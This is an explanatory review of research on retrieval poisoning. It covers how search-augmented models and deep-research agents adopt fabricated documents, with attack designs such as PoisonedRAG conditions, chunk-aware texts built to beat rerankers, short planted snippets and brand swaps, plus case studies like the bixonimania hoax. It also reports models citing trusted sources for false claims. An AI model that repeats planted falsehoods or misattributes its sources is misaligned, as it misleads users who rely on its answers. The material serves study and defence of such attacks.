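# Why language models can prefer fabricated documents to real sources

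## How does a false document come to compete with a real one?

A language model is a program that writes text using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. It lacks information from after its training ended and has other gaps, which it sometimes fills by making things up. The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search first fetches relevant documents and the model then answers using both those documents and what it learned in training. ChatGPT, Gemini and similar assistants work this way when they search the web.

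When a language model answers from search results, its answer depends on the documents it retrieves. Anyone can publish a web page, and some pages are fabricated documents, which support a false claim while looking like genuine sources. When a search returns one of these alongside a genuine source, the model has to write an answer even though the two disagree. A disagreement between retrieved documents, or between a document and the model's prior knowledge (what it learned in training and can recall unaided), is called a knowledge conflict.

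### From question to answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the simplest form of the process in two steps. In the first, an encoder, which is a model that turns text into a long list of numbers (a vector), processes the question and every text in a collection. Texts with related meanings get vectors that lie close together, so the system can score each text T against the question Q:

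S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim measures how close two vectors are, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them. The system keeps the k texts with the highest scores; k was 5 in most of the PoisonedRAG experiments. In the second step, the model receives the question and these k texts, called the candidate set, and uses them to write an answer.

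That formula doesn't measure truth, so an inaccurate text on the right subject can score as high as an accurate one, and higher if its wording is closer to the question.

Systems in practical use add further steps. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. Chunking cuts each document into passages, and retrieval scores these passages instead of whole documents. A second model, the reranker, then reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. Only the top few go to the model that writes the answer.

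Chunking and reranking stop some false documents. A document may resemble the question when scored whole, even if none of its passages does so on its own. Nie and colleagues measured this loss by dividing the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. At the smallest chunk size they tested, texts made by the PoisonedRAG method had a median ratio of 0.319, while rerankers reliably promoted a chunk only when the ratio reached about 0.70. But rerankers rank passages higher when they make sense on their own and answer the question directly, which passages from a well-written false page can do. Texts that Nie and colleagues designed with chunking and reranking in mind had a median ratio of 0.807.

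A search agent is a language model with more freedom: it issues its own searches, reads the results and writes an answer. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model, at each step, either sends out queries or stops and answers. Each search result consists of a web address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and, where available, the text of the page. In the test environment of *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a search returns only titles, addresses and timestamps, so the agent has to judge which sources are worth opening before it can read them.

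A deep research agent runs such a process over many steps and writes a report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source agents on 176 questions. On average, STORM gathered 28.4 different URLs per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. The systems then discard much of what they find. Co-STORM cuts the text to 1,000 words per turn of its internal conversation, and OmniThink selects three chunks for each section of the report. A false sentence can therefore be on a retrieved page but never reach the model that writes the report. Running many searches also brings less variety than one would expect. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one product-comparison group.

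### A lighthouse with two dates

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant when a town rebuilt its lighthouse. The town council's web page correctly dates the rebuilding to "the early 1890s", which is vague, as honest local history often is. A fabricated report gives an exact but wrong date for the reopening, 3 October 1887, along with a harbour-board file number and two supporting references.

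The report has four cues. A cue is a feature of a document, other than the truth of its claim, that may change whether a model believes the claim. The first is specificity, the amount of exact detail such as names, dates and figures. The report has this because it gives an exact day. The second is authority style, the look of an expert or institutional source, which comes from the numbered headings and the harbour board's name on the cover. The third is an identifier, a code or address that makes a source appear checkable, whether or not anyone could look it up. The report's file number is an identifier. The fourth is a citation chain, a set of documents that cite one another so that one claim seems to have several supports. The report forms a chain with its two references, but if both took the date from the report, the three documents amount to a single source.

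### Retrieval, use, adoption

For the false date to end up in the answer, the report has to get through three stages.

The first stage is retrieval, where the report must enter the candidate set. This stage alone can decide which document prevails. According to *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), a document that resembles the question can take a place among the top results and push legitimate evidence out. If the system keeps five texts and the report ranks fifth, the council page may rank sixth, and the model never sees it. Experiments treat this stage differently. Chen and colleagues assume that the false page is already in the results, so their figures cover only what happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues altered the text of pages only after an agent's own searches had returned them, so they did not test whether the false text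 would be retrieved at all.

Then the model has to use the report in some way. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) sorts answers by how the false document affected them. An answer may show no trace of the document, explicitly reject it, or reach no conclusion because the documents contradict each other. The third outcome is easy to overlook. An assistant that replies "the sources disagree about the date" has not accepted 1887, but the false document has still kept the user from getting a correct answer.

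The last stage is adoption, when the answer gives 3 October 1887 as its own conclusion. Counting every answer that contains the false date would overstate adoption, because an answer can mention the date without endorsing it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) put 100 questions from HotpotQA, a standard set that draws on Wikipedia, to a system with one false passage planted per question. The planted answer appeared in 60 of the responses, but a second language model judged that only 35 endorsed it, with another 9 unclear. Older studies that only searched for the planted words probably overstate adoption, at least where the model also had genuine evidence.

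*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of all reports that adopt a false claim as the product of two shares, the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a false document and the share of those tasks that ended in adoption. This held exactly in their data because no agent adopted a false claim without having retrieved a document for it. Two models running in the same research framework, WebThinker, had similar overall adoption rates for different reasons. Intern-S1-Pro retrieved false documents in 72% of tasks and adopted the false claim in 76.4% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. Qwen3.5-397B retrieved them in 98% of tasks but adopted the claim in only 51% of those, for an overall rate of 50%.

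During a long research process, an agent can also drop a false claim it accepted earlier. Bi and colleagues record whether an agent took up a false claim partway through, whether it then sought independent evidence, and whether it dropped the claim before the final answer, which they call recovery. They use "adoption" for provisionally accepting the claim partway through and "endorsement" for accepting it in the final answer, which Zhu and colleagues call adoption.

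### What PoisonedRAG established

The separation of retrieval from generation goes back to PoisonedRAG, the first attack to plant false knowledge in the collection behind a RAG system. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. The system must fetch the text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then produce the false answer when given the text (the generation condition).

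The comparisons show that a planted text must both be retrieved and steer the model toward the false answer. On Natural Questions, another standard question set, the model gave the false answer 3% of the time when the planted texts filled every retrieved place but contained no false evidence. When texts written to steer the model were never retrieved, it gave the false answer 2% of the time. Texts that met both conditions succeeded 97% of the time. Across the tests, the main reported success rate was about 90%, with five texts planted per question in collections of millions.

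That figure made the subject famous, but it is easy to misread because false texts took nearly every place in the candidate set. The system retrieved five texts, and the team had planted five. When the system retrieved more than five, genuine texts were included and the success rate fell. Similarly, in Dahal and Xiong's later test with the same kind of passages, the number of responses containing the planted answer rose from 60 out of 100 with one false passage to 96 with five. PoisonedRAG therefore shows what a model does when nearly every text it retrieves is false. It shows much less about how a model would treat a lighthouse report retrieved alongside the council page.

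*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) studies a setting closer to the lighthouse case, in which the evidence for the correct answer remains available to the model and competes with the false source. It also adds a third condition, that the model must credit the wrong answer to a trusted source that does not support it. This can happen because a model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the source it names need not be the one that determined its answer. In the lighthouse case, the assistant could take the 1887 date from the report and cite the council's address for it.

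### Evidence and commands

False evidence is easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which a text contains commands for the model, such as an order to give a certain answer whenever a certain question comes up. The lighthouse report makes false statements about a lighthouse but contains no commands. Prompt injection works when the model obeys a text it should have treated as material to read, whereas false evidence works while the model does what its user asked by reading the sources and reporting what they contain.

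Chen and colleagues observe that a model may refuse an embedded command and still build a fabricated fact into its answer. They tested this with matched pages that hid either commands to the agent or statements posing as evidence. Averaged over 13 models, the commands succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the statements in 2.4%. Both rates are low, and much of the second comes from one model, Gemini-3-Flash, with which the statements succeeded in 18.2% of cases. Still, the difference suggests that recent models have learned to resist commands in retrieved text better than they resist false statements there.

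Defences against prompt injection look for instructions, so they can miss a false source that contains none, which Guo notes reads like ordinary reference prose. Zhu and colleagues and Bi and colleagues deliberately left instructions out of their experiments, so their results concern only how models respond to evidence.

### When no genuine source exists

In the lighthouse example, a search could find the true answer on the council page. For many false claims, no such page exists. In March 2026, the makers of a televised consumer-protection investigation invented a fitness tracker, "Apollo-9", and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Bi and colleagues recount that several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when asked for smart health bracelets. No honest page contradicted the reviews, because people don't write pages to say that an unknown product doesn't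 exist.

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo (2026) tests models on pages retrieved by a search, after changing real products on those pages into invented ones. The search results may still include genuine pages about other products, but those pages can't show whether the invented product is real. Prior knowledge does help, as Luo found that models were more vulnerable in product categories they knew less well.

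Zhu and colleagues include both situations. Each of their false conclusions either conflicts with authoritative evidence or asserts something that does not exist, such as a feature that a chemistry program never had. To show that something did not exist, they required a record that one could reasonably expect to be complete, and did not accept a failed web search as proof. These claims are harder for an agent to handle than two conflicting dates for a lighthouse, where the disagreement is visible. To detect a non-existent product, the agent has to look for confirmation and notice that it is missing.

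### Win-rate, adoption rate and the effect of a cue

A document's win-rate is the share of its pairings with opposing documents in which the model's answer agrees with it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, defined it for real web paragraphs on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The model saw one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose. Each pair appeared in both orders, because order is known to bias the choice, and each paragraph met at least five opponents. The researchers also told the models to use only the text provided, which limits the influence of prior knowledge but can't guarantee its removal.

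Suppose a test pairs the lighthouse report with 10 documents that date the rebuilding to the 1890s, and runs each pair twice, once with the report first and once with it second, for 20 trials. The model answers 1887, the report's date, in 14 of them, so the win-rate is 14/20 = 0.70. If 8 of those wins came with the report first and 6 with it second, testing only one order would have given 0.80 or 0.60.

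To find out which cue produced a win-rate of 0.70, one needs a second version of the same report, identical except that "3 October 1887" becomes "1887". If this version wins 11 of 20 trials, its win-rate is 0.55, and the effect of the exact day is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in so few trials, so experiments average over many documents. Because any edit might shift the result a little, Wan and colleagues also compare each one with a neutral edit, which adds the words "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the paragraph.

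The adoption rate is the share of answers or reports that state the false claim as their own conclusion. If an assistant writes 100 reports on the lighthouse and 40 mention the 1887 date, but 15 of those reject it or leave it open, the other 25 have adopted it and the adoption rate is 0.25. Zhu and colleagues use a language model to judge reports by this definition, and it agreed with human readers 99.7% of the time on a sample of 300 reports.

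In a forced choice between evenly matched documents, a win-rate of 0.50 means that the document has no advantage, whereas an adoption rate of 0.50 means that half of the reports are wrong. To calculate adoption rates, Zhu and colleagues divide by all completed reports, while Bi and colleagues divide by only the runs in which the agent saw the false material. The Intern-S1-Pro result above is 55% by the first method and 76.4% by the second.

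Both teams test the effect of presentation by keeping a false claim fixed and changing how it is presented. Bi and colleagues present each claim first as a bare assertion, then in an ordinary guide or review, and then with ratings, certifications and reports that seem to confirm it. They keep the number of false pages the same throughout. Zhu and colleagues write up each false conclusion as a research paper, a news article, a blog entry and a short post, and separately vary the standing of the supposed publisher. These changes are broader than removing a day and a month from one sentence. A research paper differs from a short post in structure and voice, and also has room for far more detail, so a difference in their effects could come from authority style, specificity or both.

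## How often does the false document win?

In experiments published in 2026, false documents won from less than 5% to more than 90% of the time. Part of that range comes from differences between models, and much of the rest comes from differences between tests. The tests vary in how many of the retrieved documents are false, whether a genuine document contradicts them, whether the model could have learned the answer in training, and what the researchers count as a win.

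Five designs cover most of the range of tests. Luo's FORGE test swaps invented brands into real web pages and asks models for recommendations. WARP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, slips a sentence about an invented product or business into the search results of deep research agents. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models judge invented claims, both working alone and in groups that exchange messages and articles. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds one unreliable page to a set of genuine search results. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mixes false passages into the evidence on real claims, as part of a threat it calls adversarial environmental injection.

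| Test | False material | Genuine evidence against it | Could the model know the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | Invented brand on the top 3 of 10 pages | None directly; the other pages recommend real products | It may know the real brands | 13.3% to 73.8% of answers include the invented brand |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 13 words in one search snippet | None directly | No, the product or business is invented | 38% to 51% of reports name it, once the snippet is retrieved |
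| Yu and colleagues, one model alone | 1 fabricated article in 10 results | None; the other pages never mention the subject | Only where the claim is impossible | 88.1% of claims accepted |
| Dong and colleagues | 1 unreliable page after 5 genuine results | Varies; the genuine pages may not address the claim | Rarely, because the threats postdate training | 4.6% to 90.5% of answers unsafe |
| Zhan and colleagues | 1 false passage in 10 | Usually, since the claims are real and checkable | Often | 40.2% of verdicts wrong |

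Other results fall within the same range. MisKnow-Agent found an adoption rate of 54.7% for deep research agents, and SearchGEO found rates from 0.0% to 31.4% for search agents.

### Brands that no page could refute

For FORGE, Luo chose 225 real products in 15 categories, ran a live search for each and kept the first ten usable pages. In the main test, Luo replaced the most prominent brand on the top three pages with an invented one and left everything else unchanged, including the address, style and surrounding text. Twelve models then made recommendations from the ten pages. A model failed if the invented name appeared anywhere in its answer, though in 99% of failures the name was in the numbered list of recommendations. The invented names never appeared in 275 answers based on the unaltered pages, so the swap must have caused the failures.

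On average the models failed 42.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 13.3%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about three times as often. In 57% of failures, the invented product ranked above every real product on the list.

The models' knowledge of a market made a large difference. They failed 22.8% of the time on phones and computers but 81.7% of the time on restaurants. Luo tested this explanation by asking six models for brand recommendations without giving them any pages, and measuring how much their lists overlapped. If one model names brands A, B and C and another names B, C and D, they share two of four brands, an overlap of 0.5. Categories with more overlap tended to have lower failure rates, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories. This makes sense because a model that knows the main phone makers can notice an unfamiliar brand, but few models can know every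 restaurant in Shenzhen, the city Luo used for local recommendations.

The invented brands seem to have done less well when they competed with real ones, even though no page contained evidence against them. In a variant of the test, Luo left the real brand names in place and added a paragraph praising the invented brand to each page. On average, this promoted the invented brand less effectively than replacing the real names with it.

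FORGE's best-known figure, a failure rate of up to 27% from a single altered page, comes from a narrower test. Luo ran it on six open-weight models (models anyone can download) and only on digital products, where models' knowledge is relatively strong. Failure rates ranged from 2% to 27% when the altered page came first in the results, but only from 1% to 4% when it came anywhere from second to tenth. When Luo altered three pages, the two models with the highest overall failure rates failed about 58% and 64% of the time on digital products. A fair summary is therefore that going from one altered page to three raises the failure rate from 27% to around 60%, not to 73.8%.

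The top search result is also the most likely to be a page that any account holder can write to. In Luo's collection, 52.4% of top results were forums, blogs or other pages of this kind, about twice the share at any lower rank.

Yu and colleagues found a much higher rate with a single false document. Each of their 540 claims places an invented thing in a larger group, such as a nonexistent seventh member in the pop group IVE. Without documents, their ten models accepted between 0.0% and 9.1% of the claims. In a separate test, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B read ten search results, one of them fabricated, and accepted 88.1% of the claims. When five or more of the results were fabricated, it accepted at least 98.0%.

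Yu and colleagues had checked that the other nine results in that test never mentioned the invented thing, so the model had one document supporting the claim and none contradicting it. The lighthouse report would have the same advantage if the council's page described the lighthouse but left out the rebuilding. The 88.1% therefore shows how readily one small model relies on the only document that covers a claim, but not which document it would follow if two disagreed.

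Yu and colleagues made 135 of the 540 claims impossible. Each of these breaks a definition, a firm rule or a law of physics, so a model could have rejected it by reasoning alone. In the group experiments, four Qwen models still accepted 82.4% of the impossible claims, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible ones. Acceptance varied more by subject. The same models accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce, where new products appear all the time, and 72.4% of claims about mathematics.

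### Thirteen words on an established page

A false claim needs very little text to succeed. In the main WARP test, Zhang and colleagues added about 13 words to a search snippet, which is normally about 25 words long. The added words recommended something that does not exist, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. That recommendation appeared under a real Reddit thread about food in the city, and the agent Co-STORM then listed the restaurant as "highly recommended" alongside several real ones.

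When the search returned the altered snippet, the invented name appeared in 50.6% of Co-STORM's reports, 48.6% of STORM's and 37.8% of OmniThink's. The rates across all runs were lower because searches often missed the page. Co-STORM received the altered snippet in only 60.6% of its runs, so the invented name appeared in 30.7% of all its reports (0.606 × 0.506). Across all runs, the rate was 37.1% for STORM and 21.7% for OmniThink.

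The thirteen-word sentence had no room for headings, credentials, statistics or a reference list, so a false claim can enter a report without most of what makes a document look professional. But the sentence had the address and search ranking of an established page, and no other search result covered the invented restaurant. All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues counted every report that contained the restaurant's name, without separately judging whether the report endorsed it.

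They also varied the length of the addition, using questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription. Among the Co-STORM reports that had received the snippet, the name appeared in 15.4% with 8 words, 72.2% with 13 words, and all of them with 21 words. These percentages call for some caution, because in the main test the same agent had a rate of 41.2% on the same topic with about 13 words, 31 percentage points lower than here. It is safer to conclude that a very short mention often fails and that one full sentence is usually enough.

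Burying the false text in a longer document did little to keep it out of the reports. When the agents received complete Reddit threads with about 130 false words at the end, those words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. The invented name still appeared in 52.5% of Co-STORM's reports, 40.6% of STORM's and 29.7% of OmniThink's, again counting only runs that received the false text.

The false document's success rate varied by topic. Depending on the agent, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports that could have included it, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new roadside service looks less suspicious than an unknown cryptocurrency. They later tested 460 questions about medical supplements, after moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts to manipulate AI answers. Co-STORM received the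 false snippet in 99 of these runs and named the nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 46.5% of exposed runs and 10% of all runs.

### With contrary evidence present

Zhan and colleagues come closest to testing true evidence directly against false evidence. They took 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with fact-checkers' verdicts, and gave five models ten retrieved passages on each. With no false passages, the models reached the wrong verdict 7.9% of the time, so they could usually get the answer right from the passages, prior knowledge or both. One false passage in ten raised the error rate to 40.2%, three raised it to 55.8%, and five raised it to only 57.9%, so the first false passage increased the error rate more than the next four combined.

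The average hides a wide spread. With one false passage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 29.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 71.1%.

These rates leave out every case in which a model declined to give a verdict. If a model sees 100 claims, declines to judge 40 and gets 24 of the other 60 wrong, its error rate is 24/60, or 40%, although it gave a wrong verdict on only 24% of the claims. Luo keeps every answer in the denominator, so the real gap between the two sets of results may be larger or smaller than it looks, depending on how often the models declined.

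One false document in ten produced a rate of 88.1% for Yu and colleagues and 40.2% for Zhan and colleagues. Contrary evidence is the obvious explanation for the gap, but the two tests also used different models and claims. The group experiments by Yu and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. Six agents search a simulated web, exchange messages and keep private notes over ten rounds. One agent is instructed to promote the false claim and writes articles supporting it. The other five have no such instructions, and each publishes its own article whenever it accepts the claim.

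When the promoter stopped halfway through, 84.4% of the other agents still accepted the false claim at the end. In a second version, Yu and colleagues made a single article refuting the claim available at the halfway point, and final acceptance fell to 57.1%. The model and the claims were the same, so the refutation must account for the drop. It competed with several supporting articles and the agents' own notes, so a refutation available from the start might have reduced acceptance further.

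The SAFESEARCH tests lie somewhere in between. Dong and colleagues generated an unreliable page for each of 300 questions and placed it after the top five results of a real search. Those five results were genuine but did not necessarily address the false claim. Each threat also postdated the models' training, so their prior knowledge was of little help. Of the 17 models, GPT-4.1-mini was misled most often, giving the answer the unreliable page was meant to produce in 90.5% of cases.

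That figure covers advertising, bias, harmful advice and embedded commands as well as false facts. On the 60 misinformation questions alone, GPT-4.1-mini failed 96.7% of the time. The selection of questions pushed the rates up, because Dong and colleagues kept a question only if its page had already misled an agent running on Qwen3-8B.

The results on position seem to conflict. In FORGE, a single altered page had almost no effect when it ranked below first place, whereas Dong and colleagues put their page last and still misled most models most of the time. The kind of page probably explains much of this difference. FORGE changed one brand name on a page the search had returned, and the nine other pages offered other brands. Dong and colleagues wrote a whole page around the question, and it appeared with only five others. They also found that failures became more common when the search returned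 fewer results. A low position may protect against a false page when other pages offer alternatives, but not when the false page is the only one that answers the question.

### Stronger models and longer searches

The best models in the SAFESEARCH tests failed far less often than GPT-4.1-mini. Given the same search results, GPT-5 failed 18.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 19.8%. When models could run up to three searches of their own, these rates fell to 5.0% and 4.6%. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate also fell, to 77.8% with its own searches and 57.4% inside a deep research system. Even when they ran their own searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 10.6% of the time on misinformation, its hardest category, and GPT-5 failed 8.3% of the time on misinformation and 13.3% on harmful advice.

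Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to cross-checking, since an agent that searches again can compare sources and look into conflicts. But their design also helped the longer searches somewhat, because the false page appeared only in the first search and every later search returned only genuine pages. On the real web, a page can keep coming back, as the YouTube video did across a group of questions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

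Newer models also handle conflicting evidence better than older ones, but the improvement is smaller. Zhan and colleagues repeated their test on five models from around the start of 2026, with half of the passages false. The average error rate was 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the older five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 26.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 39.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong 52.4% of the time. The researchers did not report the newer models' results with only one false passage, which is the more realistic case.

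Larger models do not reliably resist false documents better. The two Gemini models in FORGE are one example, and the Qwen3 models in the group experiments are another, with acceptance rising from 85.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version to 94.5% for the 32-billion one. The evidence on reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer, is mixed. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning models generally resisted better, but when Luo switched reasoning off in two small models, their failure rates fell by 18 and 9 percentage points. Luo's comparison is cleaner because nothing else about each model changed, but it covers only two models and one kind of question. Other differences in training may explain why the reasoning models did better in Dong and colleagues' study.

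The newest models in the five tests are Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, from June and July 2026. Yu and colleagues tested them in the group experiments, along with GPT-5.5. Without documents, these three accepted at most 2.6% of the false claims. After ten rounds in a group, average acceptance was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5. None of the five tests covers a model released since September 2026, so the rates for current models could differ.

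Those group figures measure repeated exposure, which is a harder test than reading ten documents once. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 first answered "uncertain" about a nonexistent Xiaomi wristband, noting that only one source mentioned it. It accepted the claim a round later, after its search returned three articles about the wristband, all written by the promoter or by agents that the promoter's material had already convinced. The articles had much more effect than the conversation. Qwen3-8B agents that could search but not talk reached 85.0% acceptance, compared with 27.5% for those that could only talk.

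The quality of the false writing also seems to matter. In the main experiments, the promoter ran on the same model as the agents it was trying to convince. Yu and colleagues also ran a version in which the much weaker Qwen3-8B wrote the false articles. In the same type of network, this lowered acceptance from 47.2% to 10.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 52.3% to 30.6% for GPT-5.5. The Qwen3-8B version used only 100 claims, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they are large. A test that uses crude false documents may make a strong model look safer than it is.

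### An eye condition that did not exist

All of these experiments kept their false pages off the live web to avoid misleading real users, so they could not test commercial assistants with their own search systems. Evidence about deployed products comes mostly from individual cases, the best known of which is bixonimania.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the condition in 2024 to see whether language models would repeat it. It supposedly turned the eyelids pink or dark after too much blue light from screens. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, which draws on an April 2026 feature in Nature, reports that the false studies were full of hints for human readers. The condition's name ends in "mania", a psychiatric term that no eye condition would carry. The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy, and the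 listed funder is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

Chatbots still presented the fabricated condition as real. Google's Gemini attributed the condition to blue light and advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people. ChatGPT offered it as a diagnosis to users who described their symptoms.

A common explanation is that the fake studies looked like real medical research. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* puts it this way, and dates the chatbots' answers to the weeks after the studies went online. The order of events does not fit:

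- In March 2024, Osmanovic Thunström began to describe the condition in online posts. Smithsonian Magazine mentions two blog posts on the website Medium.
- On 13 April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an interesting and relatively rare condition, according to *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), in the Greek newspaper To Vima.
- On 26 April, the first fake study appeared on a preprint server, a site for research that has not gone through peer review. The date comes from Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.
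- On 27 April, Perplexity gave its prevalence figure, by the date in Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO*.
- On 6 May, the second fake study followed: *Bixonimania*, by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep" (2024).

Copilot answered 13 days before the first study appeared. If these dates are right, the format of the studies cannot explain its answer, and the blog posts are the likely source. Perplexity answered one day after the first study appeared, so it could have drawn on the study or the posts, or made up the number. The scholarly format may have influenced later answers, but we can't tell from this case, because nobody compared the same false condition in plain and scholarly form.

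As with the Apollo-9 fitness tracker, no genuine source existed for any of the early answers, so anyone who searched for the word would have found only the material that Osmanovic Thunström had planted. This resembles the 88.1% result, in which only one of the documents covered the subject. ChatGPT's diagnoses may be different. If those users described sore eyelids without naming the condition, many genuine medical sources could have competed with the planted material, and ChatGPT still named the invented condition.

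People made the same mistake. A paper in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus cited one of the fake studies and described bixonimania as an emerging form of a real skin condition around the eyes. The journal retracted the paper only after Nature got in touch, and according to Hindustan Times, the journal's editor no longer had confidence in its accuracy or provenance. The preprint server withdrew the second study on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". Its abstract was written in ordinary research style. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 50 participants, some of whom spent twelve hours a day under blue light of 500 to 700 nanometres. That range runs from green to red, another clue that a careful reader could have caught.

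The chatbots' answers had changed by 2026, though not all at once. Straight Arrow News, citing Nature, reports that Perplexity was still describing bixonimania as an emerging disease in April, while ChatGPT said that the condition was probably made up or fringe. About a month after Nature's feature, a Hindustan Times writer asked ChatGPT, which replied that it did not recognise bixonimania as a standard medical term. Google said that the earlier answers came from older models, and OpenAI said that its current models give more accurate health information. Both may be right, but by then a web search for the word could, for the first time, return genuine sources, namely news articles explaining the hoax. The better answers therefore do not prove that the models had become better at judging sources.

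### How much doubtful material reaches users

Individual cases do not show how often deployed products encounter bad sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) studied one part of this question in *Synthetic Sources?*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 human-written questions about politics, health and the environment, and examined the sources cited in the answers. They estimated that AI had generated about 16% of those sources, and found that all four products cited some AI-generated sources.

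Fluent, well-organised prose once took some effort, so a reader could treat it as weak evidence that someone had cared about the content. If AI writes a sixth of what these products cite, that evidence is even weaker. That share doesn't measure how many answers were wrong, because an AI-generated page can be accurate and a person can write a false one.

Dong and colleagues judged that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results for everyday questions (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites, which publish shallow pages with heavy advertising or no verifiable sources. They then asked a Qwen3-8B agent 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, with and without web search, and planted no documents in the results. Search changed the answer in 46 cases. When the researchers read through these changes, they often found the agent more willing to accept a risky or unproven treatment, although some changes of this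 kind should be improvements.

Products also differ in which pages they rely on. Zhang and colleagues gave their 176 questions to two commercial deep research agents and counted citations to sites where any user can post, such as Reddit and YouTube. These sites made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, or 3 out of 748. A planted comment therefore seems to have fewer chances to influence OpenAI's agent. However, the citation counts are a lower bound on how much the agents use these sites, because an agent can take something from one page and cite another.

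## Does detail persuade a model, or does fit to the question?

A document fabricated to answer one question usually contains more exact detail than a genuine page, and it also fits the question better because its author knew what someone would ask. Suppose the invented harbour-board report opens with the date the lighthouse reopened, while the council's page covers the town's whole history and mentions the rebuilding once, halfway down. If an assistant prefers the report, the exact date may be the reason. But the assistant may instead have followed whichever document answered the question most directly, in which case a vaguer report would have worked just as well.

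To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need four versions of the report. With invented win-rates, the results might look like this:

| Date given in the report | Report opens with the date | Report mentions the date in passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1887 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 1887 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Here the exact day adds 0.05 and the direct opening adds 0.25. A researcher who compared only the version that has both features with the version that has neither would find a gap of 0.30 and might credit all of it to detail. Most tests of fabricated documents have this problem, because they compare a page written for the question with whatever pages a search returned.

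Detail and fit to the question also overlap. Someone who asks when a lighthouse reopened wants a date, so an exact date is both more detailed and a better fit. The tower's height or the keeper's name would also add detail, but neither helps answer the question. Studies that seem to disagree about whether detail persuades models have often added different kinds of detail.

A false claim can succeed with little detail. Zhang and colleagues showed this by inserting 13-word sentences into search results. Those sentences did fit the question, since each appeared under a real discussion of the same subject.

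### Opposed web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein, who introduced the win-rate in 2024, made an early attempt to separate detail from fit. They built a collection called ConflictingQA from contentious yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4, such as whether compression garments improve athletic performance. They turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and kept the passage from each page that best matched the question. For LLaMA-2 Chat, one of the five models they tested, this produced 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words.

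They first looked for properties that winning passages shared. Neither the readability of a passage nor the variety of its vocabulary correlated with its win-rate. Positive sentiment and predictable wording had small effects that differed between models. Similarity to the question, measured with vectors much as in a search system, correlated strongly with win-rate in every model except GPT-4. The GPT-4 analysis covered only 38 passages, so it could easily have missed a relationship.

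Pages that stick to a question may also argue better, so a correlation can't show that fit caused the wins. Wan, Wallace and Klein therefore edited the passages that argued for "yes" and measured how the win-rates changed, using the added "Thanks for reading!" as the neutral comparison. Win-rates rose significantly with four edits that made a passage more relevant, which were rewriting it to suit the question, adding keywords, stating at the top which question it addressed, and adding one sentence that made its answer obvious. Six other edits changed things that people tend to care about, including the amount of information, scientific references, the author's contact details, and how confident, technical or objective the text sounded. Compared with the neutral edit, these had no effect or made the passage less convincing.

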